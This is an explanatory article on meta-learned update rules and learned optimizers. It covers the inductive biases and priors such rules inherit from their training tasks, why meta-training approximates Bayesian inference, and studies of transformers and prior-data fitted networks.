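# Inductive biases inherited by meta-learned update rules and learned optimizers

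## What is a learned update rule, and what is an inductive bias?

A machine learning system's update rule is the procedure that turns new data into a changed model, belief or behaviour. For most of the field's history, people have written update rules by hand, as short equations. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, they train the rule as well, by running it on many tasks and adjusting it until it becomes good at learning further tasks of the same sort.

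A rule produced by such training carries assumptions into every later task. These come partly from the training tasks, but also from the architecture of the rule's network and the training setup. They let the rule learn from a handful of examples where a general-purpose method might need thousands, but they cause errors when a new task breaks a regularity that held throughout training. Enough data can overcome some of these assumptions, while others are hard limits that no later data can remove.

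### The choices inside an ordinary update rule

The standard hand-written rule is gradient descent. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers; call the list $\theta$. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the network does on the data. One step of the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta_t)$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far they move.

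The data enters this formula only through the loss. A designer chose everything else, including the step size, the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the network. The designer also chose the loss function. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, points out that the same prediction error can be scored by its absolute size or by its square, and that such choices affect both the path of learning and the final model. The form of the formula is a choice too. This one uses only the current gradient, whereas a popular variant called momentum adds a fading record of earlier gradients, and some classical methods also use the curvature of the loss. Meta-learning uses training, rather than a designer, to make one or more of these choices.

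### The inner loop and meta-training

This kind of training has two levels. In the inner loop, the update rule carries out the learning within one task. Meta-training, or the outer loop, runs across many tasks and shapes the update rule. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives an example in which one task is to tell cats from dogs in photographs and another is to tell cats from horses, with only a few pictures of each animal. The inner loop learns one of these distinctions, and the outer loop searches for whatever makes all of them quick to learn.

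Let $\phi$ stand for everything that meta-training may adjust, and let $U_\phi$ be the update rule that results. Given the training data $D_T^{\text{train}}$ of a task $T$, the rule produces an adapted model. Meta-training then solves

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)} \left[ L_T^{\text{test}}\!\left( U_\phi(D_T^{\text{train}}) \right) \right].$$

Meta-training draws tasks from $p(T)$, the meta-training distribution, which consists of the training tasks and their frequencies. For each task, it runs the inner loop on the task's training data and measures the adapted model's loss on other data from the same task. It then chooses the $\phi$ that makes the average loss over tasks small. Because the loss is averaged, failing badly on a rare kind of task raises it only slightly.

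This objective scores the model only after adaptation, on data that the inner loop did not use. *Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Jose and colleagues, 2022) explains that using the same data at both levels can produce a rule that fits its training tasks but fails on new ones. The more familiar practice is to train one model on all tasks pooled together, then fine-tune it on a new one, but the pooled training does not take the later fine-tuning into account. Once meta-training ends, $\phi$ stays fixed and the inner loop runs on its own.

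### Four places where a learned rule can live

The letter $\phi$ hides a good deal of variety, since researchers have put the trainable part of the rule in quite different places.

The simplest is the starting weights. In model-agnostic meta-learning, usually shortened to MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, the inner loop is plain gradient descent, and $\phi$ is the point from which it starts:

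$$\theta_T' = \phi - \alpha \nabla L_T(\phi).$$

Meta-training adjusts $\phi$ so that performance on a typical task is as good as possible after one or a few such steps. This requires differentiating through the inner step, which means taking a gradient of a gradient. After meta-training, the starting point $\phi$ is frozen, so every new task begins from the same values, but all the weights can still change during the task.

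As a toy example, suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$, and each task has loss $(\theta - c)^2$ for some number $c$. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ from the starting point $\phi$ leaves a loss of $(1-2\alpha)^2(\phi - c)^2$. For a small fixed step size, the average loss over tasks is lowest when $\phi$ is the mean of all the $c$'s, so meta-training moves the starting point to that mean. This bias is soft because further training on a task can mostly undo it. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to $c$ by $1-2\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ only about a tenth of the distance is left after ten steps.

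A second place is a separate network that does the updating. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the hand-written step with the output $g_t$ of such a network:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla L(\theta_t), \phi).$$

This learned optimizer is recurrent, meaning that it keeps an internal state from one step to the next and can therefore respond to the history of gradients. To stay small, it applies the same small network separately to every weight of the network being trained, with a separate internal state for each. After meta-training, the optimizer's own weights $\phi$ are frozen, and only its internal state and the network being trained still change.

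The third kind is harder to spot because nothing in it looks like an update. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained a recurrent network to collect as much reward as possible over several attempts at the same task, giving it its past actions and rewards as inputs alongside its current observation. The network keeps its internal state between attempts but loses it when the task changes. To do well, it has to use its early attempts to work out which task it is in. After meta-training, all the weights are frozen, so the network stores whatever it learns about the current task in its activations. In-context learning is also of this kind, since a language model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

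Finally, the learned part can be the loss. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where rewards are often rare and late, and an agent needs a more immediate signal to improve its policy (the mapping from situations to actions). In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft and colleagues (2018) trained a loss function so that agents that minimise it end up with high reward. The parameters of the loss are then frozen, and a new agent uses it to train its policy from scratch. By default, their loss does not take the reward as an input. They supplied the reward only where it could not already be inferred from the environment, so in the other cases the loss itself encodes what counts as progress. A recent example is Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl*. It uses a meta-network to define the loss for an agent's policy and for a set of predictions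 with no predefined meaning.

Where a learned rule is stored affects how widely it can be reused. MAML's starting weights fit only networks of the same design, and in the recurrent agent of Duan and colleagues, the learner and the learning algorithm are the same network and cannot be separated. A learned optimizer or learned loss is separate from the network it trains, so it can be applied to networks created after meta-training. This makes it more useful, but also more likely to be used under conditions that meta-training didn't cover.

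### Inductive bias, prior and support

In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything, other than the data, that influences the conclusion a learner reaches. Griffiths (2020) uses the term in this sense in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. Every learner needs an inductive bias because a finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many generalisations, and the examples alone cannot determine which to choose. The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready also show that no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A learner does well on some problems because its assumptions suit them. Griffiths contrasts a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error, relying on data, with a newborn gazelle that relies on inductive bias to run shortly after birth. On this view, evolution gave the gazelle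 its inductive bias, much as an outer loop gives one to a learned update rule.

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their feedback or behaviour and acts on the inference. A simple example is a household thermostat that infers what temperature people want from how they turn its dial, then heats the house accordingly. The turns of the dial are its data. Its inductive bias is everything else that shapes its conclusion, including the assumption that a person who turns the dial is uncomfortable, rather than, for example, a small child playing with it.

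One part of that bias is the prior, the weight a learner gives each possibility before it sees any data from the task. Suppose the manufacturer gave 20 degrees a weight of 0.9, 17 degrees a weight of 0.1, and everything else zero. The support of the prior is the set of possibilities with more than zero weight, here just 20 and 17. A learner that follows Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the new data under that possibility, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

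Now suppose someone turns the dial down every evening, and that this is three times as likely if the household wants 17 degrees as it is if the household wants 20. The odds start at nine to one in favour of 20, are even after two evenings, and reach nine to one in favour of 17 after four. If the household does want 17, the prior only keeps the house too warm for a few nights. But if the household wants 12 degrees, and 12 has a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability, because zero times any number is zero. The thermostat instead assigns more and more probability to the nearest temperature on its list, which is wrong.

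Enough evidence can overcome a tiny prior weight, but not a weight of zero. Suppose the manufacturer had given 12 degrees a weight of one in a billion, and each evening's evidence were three times as likely under 12 as under 17. Then 12 would be in the lead after seventeen evenings. Over a single weekend, though, nobody could tell this thermostat from one that gave 12 a weight of zero. Seeing a learner fail on little data therefore doesn't show whether its bias is soft or hard.

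Neural networks seldom contain an explicit list of possibilities with weights attached, so an older pair of terms is useful for describing their biases. Raymond distinguishes representational bias, which determines what solutions are available to the learner, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which the learner searches them and the one it settles on. A model that can only draw straight lines has a representational bias against curves, and more data will not change that. Representational bias roughly corresponds to support, though a network may be able to represent a solution that its update rule would never reach from any likely starting point. Griffiths notes that choosing an inductive bias by meta-training resembles learning a prior, and for at least one popular method the correspondence is exact.

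### The assumptions of the outer loop

Meta-training makes some choices that a designer would otherwise make, but someone still has to set it up. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions that enter at this point the *meta-inductive bias*. It covers which quantities the outer loop may tune and which algorithm tunes them. A further level of training could make these choices too, but it would bring its own assumptions. The meta-training distribution is another such choice, and Duan and colleagues describe theirs as reflecting the prior they want the agent to have. When the outer loop measures success is also a choice. Raymond observes that scoring after a few inner steps favours rules that adapt fast, while scoring at the end of learning favours a good final result.

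Which quantities meta-training can tune may affect a rule's inductive bias a great deal, even when the tasks and objective stay the same. In the toy problem with a single weight, meta-training could move only the starting point and settled on the mean of the tasks. If it can also tune the step size, it finds $\alpha = 1/2$, at which a single step lands exactly on $c$ from any start, so the bias towards the mean disappears. But the new rule relies on a worse assumption, that every task's loss is equally steep. On a task with loss $3(\theta - c)^2$, each step overshoots and doubles the distance to the answer, whereas the earlier rule with $\alpha = 0.1$ would have converged.

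Leaving more to the outer loop is therefore not always an improvement. Chen and colleagues warn that with too much freedom and too few tasks, the learned bias fits the training tasks but fails to prepare the learner for new ones, a failure they call meta-overfitting. Designers often guard against it by limiting the rule's inputs. The learned reinforcement learning rule in Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, receives rewards, the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and the agent's own predictions, but never the raw observation or the identity of the action. The rule can thus train agents in environments with entirely different images and controls. But no amount of meta-training could make it treat a particular sight as a warning from the first step, even if that sight meant danger in every training environment.

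## Why does meta-training produce something close to Bayesian inference?

Suppose a network is meta-trained to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it, with a penalty that depends on how good the prediction was. If the sequences come from many different tasks, the average penalty is lowest when the network uses the meta-training distribution as its prior and applies Bayes' rule to every new observation. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* for update rules that work through a network's memory, such as in-context learning and the recurrent agents of Duan and colleagues.

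### From average loss to Bayes' rule

In a simple example, a bag holds identical-looking coins, half of which land heads with probability 0.3 and half with probability 0.7. Each training sequence consists of repeated tosses of one coin from the bag. In a million sequences, the first toss will come up heads about 500,000 times, 350,000 of them with 0.7 coins and 150,000 with 0.3 coins. The second toss will also be heads in about 245,000 of the 0.7-coin cases and 45,000 of the 0.3-coin cases. That is 290,000 of the 500,000, or 58 per cent, so the best forecast for another head after one head is 0.58.

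Bayes' rule gives the same number. Seeing one head raises the probability of holding a 0.7 coin from 0.5 to 0.7, so the probability that the next flip is heads is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network or label the coins, because the frequencies in the training data already reflect the calculation.

The general proof uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let $T$ be a task, drawn from the meta-training distribution $p(T)$, and let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be a sequence of observations from it. Each observation acts as test data when the network forecasts it and as training data afterwards. Multiplying a forecaster's probabilities for the successive observations gives its probability for the whole sequence, $q(x)$, so its total log loss on the sequence is $-\log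 q(x)$. Averaged over tasks and sequences, the loss is

$$\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T)\,\bigl[-\log q(x)\bigr].$$

The forecaster never sees $T$, so the term in square brackets does not depend on it. That allows the sum over tasks to move inside:

$$-\sum_x m(x) \log q(x), \qquad m(x) = \sum_T p(T)\, p(x \mid T).$$

Here $m(x)$ is how often the sequence $x$ turns up in meta-training, whichever task produced it. Adding and subtracting $\log m(x)$ splits the loss in two:

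$$-\sum_x m(x) \log m(x) \; + \; \sum_x m(x) \log \frac{m(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The left-hand sum does not depend on the forecaster. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $m$. The best forecaster therefore gives every sequence the probability with which meta-training produces it.

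To forecast a single observation, such a forecaster divides the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one:

$$q(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{m(x_{1:t+1})}{m(x_{1:t})} = \sum_T p(T \mid x_{1:t})\; p(x_{t+1} \mid T, x_{1:t}).$$

The right-hand side is the posterior predictive. It averages the forecasts that suit each possible task, weighting each by $p(T \mid x_{1:t})$. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to $p(T)\,p(x_{1:t} \mid T)$, where the prior $p(T)$ is the meta-training distribution.

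Other penalties lead to related results. If the penalty is squared error, the best single-number answer is the posterior mean. If an agent chooses actions and collects rewards, its best strategy is a *Bayes-optimal* policy, which maximises expected total reward under the prior and accounts for the value of the information that actions bring.

### What the proof needs, and what amortization buys

The proof compares all possible forecasters, but meta-training can only search among those that a particular network can implement. The network has to be large enough to represent the posterior predictive and have enough memory to hold the relevant information from the past. Meta-training also has to sample many sequences and reach the minimum of the loss. The guarantee is about an average over $p(T)$, so it applies to new tasks only if they come from that distribution.

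Networks that are too small or trained too little can miss structure entirely. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences for which they could also compute the exact Bayesian forecast. In one set, each symbol encoded a pair of independently evolving values, and the encoding changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol more than a forecaster that knew the source, slightly worse than the 0.124 for a Bayesian calculation that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers lost 0.040, close to the 0.038 for the exact Bayesian forecast. The larger networks also trained on four times as many sequences, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or training made the difference.

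Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, so a trained network's prior may differ from the one its training tasks define. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) therefore treats the trained network's prior as something to measure.

When the conditions do hold, meta-training makes Bayesian forecasting much more practical. An exact Bayesian forecast requires a sum over every possible task, which is usually too large to compute. Meta-training instead adjusts the network on randomly drawn tasks, and averaging over many draws takes the place of the sum. This is called amortized inference because most of the computation happens in advance, in one long, compute-intensive training run, and each later forecast takes a single forward pass.

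For coins, such a network needs to track only two numbers, the counts of heads and tails, so heads then tails should leave it in the same state as tails then heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its internal states. The states formed a lattice much like the grid of possible counts, although they had not explicitly trained the network to count.

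With amortization, nobody can simply edit the prior, as an engineer could edit the thermostat's list of temperatures, because the same network weights encode the prior and carry out the updating. The direct way to change the prior is to train the network again on different tasks.

Meta-training can also happen without anyone setting it up. Ortega and colleagues consider a learner with limited memory that trains on one endless stream of data. Because it has finitely many internal states, it must return to some state repeatedly, and the stretches between returns act like separate tasks. Training on the stream then has the same effect as training on a collection of tasks that nobody chose, which they note makes it hard to control what the learner will learn.

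### Soft leanings and hard limits

The coins can now show how much a prior matters. Suppose the bias of each training coin, its probability of heads, comes from a Beta distribution. This is a standard family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1, with two settings $a$ and $b$. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior predictive for heads is

$$\frac{a + h}{a + b + h + t},$$

so the prior acts like $a$ heads and $b$ tails seen before the first real toss. Beta(1,1) makes every bias equally likely. Beta(10,10) favours coins that are nearly fair, with most biases between 0.3 and 0.7.

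If a new coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, a rule trained on Beta(1,1) forecasts a $9/12 = 0.75$ chance of heads on the next toss, while one trained on Beta(10,10) forecasts $18/30 = 0.60$. Both follow Bayes' rule on the same evidence, and their forecasts differ only because they were trained on different coins. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecasts would be 0.799 and 0.794, a difference that would hardly matter.

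The bag of 0.3 and 0.7 coins leads to a different kind of rule. If $w$ is the posterior probability of a 0.7 coin, the forecast is

$$0.7\,w + 0.3\,(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4\,w.$$

Since $w$ cannot exceed 1, the forecast cannot exceed 0.7. If the coin's bias is 0.9, the rule soon assigns a probability close to 1 to a bias of 0.7, and its forecast stays near 0.7. The table shows each ideal rule's forecast for this coin, assuming that exactly nine tosses in ten come up heads.

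| Coins in meta-training | After 10 tosses | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.833 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.633 | 0.833 | 0.892 |
| Bias 0.3 or 0.7 only | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The Beta(10,10) rule has a *soft leaning* towards fair coins. The rule trained on two sorts of coin has a *hard limit*, because 0.9 is outside the support of its prior. After ten tosses, the rule with the hard limit is still closer to the truth. The Beta(10,10) rule becomes more accurate only after about twenty tosses, so a shorter test would rank the two rules in the wrong order.

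A bound on the cost of a bad prior makes the distinction precise. The probability $m(x)$ is a sum over tasks, so it is at least as large as the contribution of the true task $T^*$ alone, which is $p(T^*)\,p(x \mid T^*)$. Taking logarithms, the ideal rule's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the task by at most

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p(T^*)} \text{ bits}.$$

If the true task had a prior weight of one in a thousand, the rule loses at most ten bits in total, however long the sequence. If the weight was zero, the bound is infinite and doesn't limit the loss.

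A continuous prior such as a Beta distribution assigns zero probability to any single bias, and the extra loss from using it grows slowly with the number of tosses. On 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, the Beta(1,1) rule loses about 5 bits more than a forecaster who knew the bias was 0.9, and the Beta(10,10) rule loses about 16 more. The rule trained on two types of coin loses 169 more, and this gap grows by about a sixth of a bit with each further toss.

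The Beta(1,1) rule's prior covers every bias, but that doesn't help with tasks structured differently from its training tasks. It was trained only on coins with a fixed bias and independent tosses. A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails is perfectly predictable, but this rule would forecast roughly 0.5 forever.

Feder and Urbanke tested a structural limit of this sort. They trained transformers on sequences drawn from 64 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of values that evolved independently, and this time the code matching symbols to pairs never changed. Then they scrambled the symbols, so that the two values in each pair were no longer independent under the old code. They calculated that the loss of an ideal Bayesian forecaster with the training family as its prior would level off at 2.237 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the forecaster's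 calculated loss was 2.299 bits per symbol and the transformer's loss was 2.309. The scrambled sequences had a learnable pattern, but neither forecaster could fully use it.

Feder and Urbanke also changed the source partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. In the coin example, the ideal rule adapts slowly to such a change. After 100 tosses of a 0.3 coin, there are about 40 more tails than heads. If someone then swaps in a 0.7 coin, the rule needs roughly another 100 tosses before it rates the two sorts of coin equally likely, because it still gives the old tosses full weight. In the experiment, the transformer's loss jumped at the switch and then declined as slowly as that of the exact Bayesian calculation.

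### Tests against exact Bayesian agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran an early systematic test of the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose tasks simple enough that they could compute the ideal solution. In ten tasks, a network predicted the next observation from a source such as a biased coin, a three-sided die or a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs to collect as much reward as it can. Every episode lasted 20 steps and began with new task parameters drawn from a known prior.

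The researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each task. For the forecasting tasks, they gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and measured the divergence between their forecasts. For the bandit tasks, which can have several equally good policies, they compared rewards instead. In both cases, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agents. Separate training runs differed early on but converged to the same behaviour, and the agreement held when episodes were extended to 30 steps. Networks that could see only a few recent observations did much worse, which is consistent with the condition on memory.

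Matching outputs don't show how the network produces them, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the recurrent network's internal states with those of the Bayesian agent. They trained a small auxiliary network to translate the recurrent network's state into the Bayesian agent's state, which for a coin is the count of heads and tails. The Bayesian agent could then continue from the translated state and give nearly the same outputs as the recurrent network. Translation in the other direction was less successful. When they inserted translated Bayesian states into the recurrent network, its outputs were sometimes clearly wrong. They suspect that the network keeps more information than it needs. For example, it may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, although the correct forecast is the same for both.

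The internal evidence from the bandit tasks is weak, because the states of untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as well as those of trained networks did. This is probably because a large random network already gives each history a distinct state. The match in outputs is stronger evidence, but the result covers only small networks on tasks with exact solutions, with test episodes drawn from the training distribution. Mikulik and colleagues say that on harder problems the network may be unable to implement the ideal policy, or training may fail to find it.

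Later work has found similar agreement in transformers. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a mixture of task families gave forecasts close to those of the exact Bayesian mixture. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins of every bias, then tested both on 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 forecasts, the narrower training reduced the loss by 2.293 bits, close to the 2.290 bits given by the exact Bayesian calculation. They point out that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior internally. But behaviour matters most for the question of what a rule inherits, and on these tasks it follows the prior closely.

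### Priors written as simulators

If training tasks determine the prior, a designer can choose a prior by writing a program that generates tasks. *Prior-data fitted networks*, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, use this idea. The designer writes a simulator that generates random data sources and draws an artificial dataset from each. A network, usually a transformer, then learns to predict a held-out data point from the rest of its dataset. The trained network takes a real dataset as input and outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution in one forward pass, with no change to its weights. TabPFN, the best-known example, works on tables of data.

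A simulator can encode assumptions that would be very hard to write as a formula, but it can also encode assumptions that its designer never noticed. Estimating cause and effect is a well-studied example. If doctors give radiotherapy mostly to their sickest patients, treated patients may do worse on average than untreated ones, even when the treatment helps. This distortion is called confounding, and an analyst can correct for it if the data include the characteristics that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

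Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measured how much confounding the simulators behind three such networks produce. They drew 512 artificial datasets of 10,000 cases from each simulator and compared the true average effect of the treatment with the raw difference between treated and untreated groups. The gap was mostly close to zero, so the networks learned from data in which confounding was rare, although nobody had decided that it should be. One likely reason it was rare is that a simulator that invents the rules for treatment and outcomes separately will seldom make both depend on the same characteristics.

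In theory, this can cause two problems. With some very general priors, the resulting bias never disappears, however much data arrives. More typically, it shrinks, but more slowly than the network's stated uncertainty, which normally falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ cases. If the bias falls only as $1/\sqrt[4]{n}$, then going from 100 cases to 10,000 makes the range of likely answers ten times narrower but the bias only about three times smaller. The range may then exclude the truth, even though the truth was in the support of the prior. A leaning that is soft in principle can therefore still make the system's stated confidence less reliable as data accumulates. Melnychuk and colleagues could not calculate how large the bias is in existing networks because both the simulators and the networks are too complex.

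Their remedy corrects a trained network's estimate of the treatment effect, using an estimate of how likely each person was to receive the treatment. In their experiments, the corrected results approached those of established statistical methods as data increased. One condition for guaranteeing this result is that an error term shrinks with more data, but in a check the term began to grow again above about 5,000 training cases. The correction also requires a statistician to know, from outside the network, which feature of the prior causes the problem.

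A simulator can also represent the wrong kind of problem. *CausalFM*, one of the three networks, can be trained for several kinds of causal problem, each with its own assumptions about which influences the data record. In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), a version trained for the wrong kind consistently gave worse estimates than one trained for the right kind, but varying the strength of unrecorded influences within the simulator had little effect.

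The obvious response, making the simulator more varied, spreads the prior more thinly. Prior weights must sum to one, so spreading them evenly over a thousand times as many possibilities leaves each with a thousandth of its former weight. By the bound above, that can add up to ten bits of loss before the rule settles on the right one. Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, prove that even a network that is ideal on average over its simulator may approach the truth slowly on a particular problem, and that a more diverse prior can make this worse. They tested three successive versions of TabPFN on data from a simulator adapted from the original one, and the errors of the newer versions fell more slowly as data increased. Their solution changes the simulator or the training targets so that the network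 learns faster about one quantity, which the designer must choose in advance.

### Inputs that training never produced

The hard limits described so far apply to the ideal rule, and a trained network can differ from that rule wherever the training loss does not penalize the difference. Because the loss is an average over sequences, those that almost never occur have almost no influence on the weights.

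A coin of bias 0.9 typically gives about 90 heads in 100 tosses. The bag of 0.3 and 0.7 coins produces 90 or more heads less than once in a million sequences. After such a sequence the ideal rule forecasts 0.7, but a network that answered 0.85, or 0.1, would have practically the same training loss. A trained network might happen to forecast above 0.7, closer to the coin's true bias, or it might do worse than the ideal rule. The theorem doesn't determine which, because that depends on how the network generalizes from common sequences to rare ones.

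Soft leanings are uncertain for the same reason. Given flips from a coin with a bias of 0.9, the Beta(10,10) rule should slowly converge to that value, but only about four in a million of its training coins have a bias above 0.9. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on 800,000 coins in the longer of its two training runs. Had those coins come from Beta(10,10), about three would have had a bias above 0.9, giving the transformer very few examples from which to learn to overcome its initial leaning.

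Sequence length raises the same problem. Ortega and colleagues warn that accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues coped with 30 steps after training on 20, but that is weak evidence about how they would handle 2,000. Some inputs have zero probability under the training distribution. If no training coin ever landed on its edge and a new coin does, the formula for the posterior predictive divides zero by zero. Two networks that agree on every sequence of heads and tails have the same training loss, even if they make different forecasts after a coin lands on its edge.

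## Is the learned prior just the set of training tasks?

The meta-training distribution is often a finite list of tasks, and a new task is almost certainly not on it. A network with exactly that list as its prior could never learn the new task. Transformers sometimes learn such tasks, so their priors must be wider than the list. How much wider depends on the number of tasks, the network's preference for simple solutions and the length of training.

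### One list of tasks, two possible priors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, showed this with linear regression. In their experiment, a task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. Each example pairs a random input $x$, also eight numbers, with a target

$$y = w^\top x + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. A transformer receives up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each target from the examples before it. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a standard normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. Afterwards they tested the transformer on new vectors from the same normal distribution.

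The transformer could end up with either of two priors, the list of $M$ tasks or the normal distribution behind it. Each has its own ideal predictor. If the prior is the list, the best estimate of $w$ after $k$ examples is

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2\right).$$

This is a weighted average of the training tasks, and a task's weight $p_i$ falls quickly as its errors on the examples grow. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call it the memorizing predictor. If the prior is the normal distribution, the best estimate is

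$$\hat{w} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far and $\mathbf{y}$ holds their targets. This is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a linear model while pulling the estimate towards zero. The term $\sigma^2 I$ supplies the pull, which matters less as examples accumulate. Wurgaft and colleagues call this the generalizing predictor, because it doesn't depend on which tasks were in training.

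A case with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks had slopes of $-1$ and $+1$, and a new task has a slope of 0.4, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.4$ in every example. After one example, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 0.92 and the generalizing predictor 0.32. After 16 examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.39. More examples move the memorizing predictor towards the nearest training slope, while the generalizing predictor approaches the correct slope as its bias towards zero shrinks.

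### The task-diversity threshold

The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so an ideally trained transformer would match it. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did match it, predicting accurately on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, both came closer to ridge regression, but the transformer did so much faster. With 32,768 training tasks, the transformer did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorizing predictor still did much worse.

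The transformer seems to do more than blur training tasks that it cannot store precisely. Raventós and colleagues gave the memorizing predictor a blurred prior, with a cloud of similar tasks around each training task. The transformer still did better on new tasks, even when they chose the cloud width that worked best for the predictor on those tasks.

They also varied the number of training sequences while keeping the list of tasks fixed. With shorter lists, more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the memorizing predictor, as expected. But somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks the effect reversed, and more training on the same list brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. This reversal marks the *task-diversity threshold*. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain it, since the standard run had 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks.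 Above the threshold, the transformer learned a solution that had a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor but worked on tasks outside the training list.

The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. For a transformer with half as many layers and half the width, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Making this smaller transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the larger one did not change it. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

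The threshold rose slowly with the size of the problem, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for vectors of 8 numbers to $2^{15}$ for 16 numbers and $2^{16}$ for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover all possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the vector, so the transformer cannot have generalized by having a training task close to every new one.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the training list. But ridge regression is Bayesian, with the normal distribution as its prior. The experiment does not explain why the network acquired that prior when a different one would have given it a lower loss.

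### Why generalization can appear and then fade

Wurgaft and colleagues studied this question in three settings, each with a finite list of training tasks. The first was linear regression. In the second, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the transformer predicted the next ball from those already drawn. In the third, the transformer received a series of labelled items and had to label a noisy copy of one of them.

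The same pattern appeared in all three. For a given amount of training, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor and those trained on many tasks like the generalizing one. But with an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer first behaved like the generalizing predictor and then, as training continued, like the memorizing one. Aaditya Singh and colleagues had described this effect, known as *transient generalization*, in 2023.

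The explanation that Wurgaft and colleagues propose treats meta-training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as its hypotheses. The training data is evidence for whichever predictor fits it better, and a simplicity bias acts as the prior. After $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) \; - \; \Delta K(M).$$

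Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex that predictor is. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. No method can compute this length exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data and raising the compressed size to a fitted power. The memorizing predictor must store every task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, whereas the generalizing predictor needs only its general formula.

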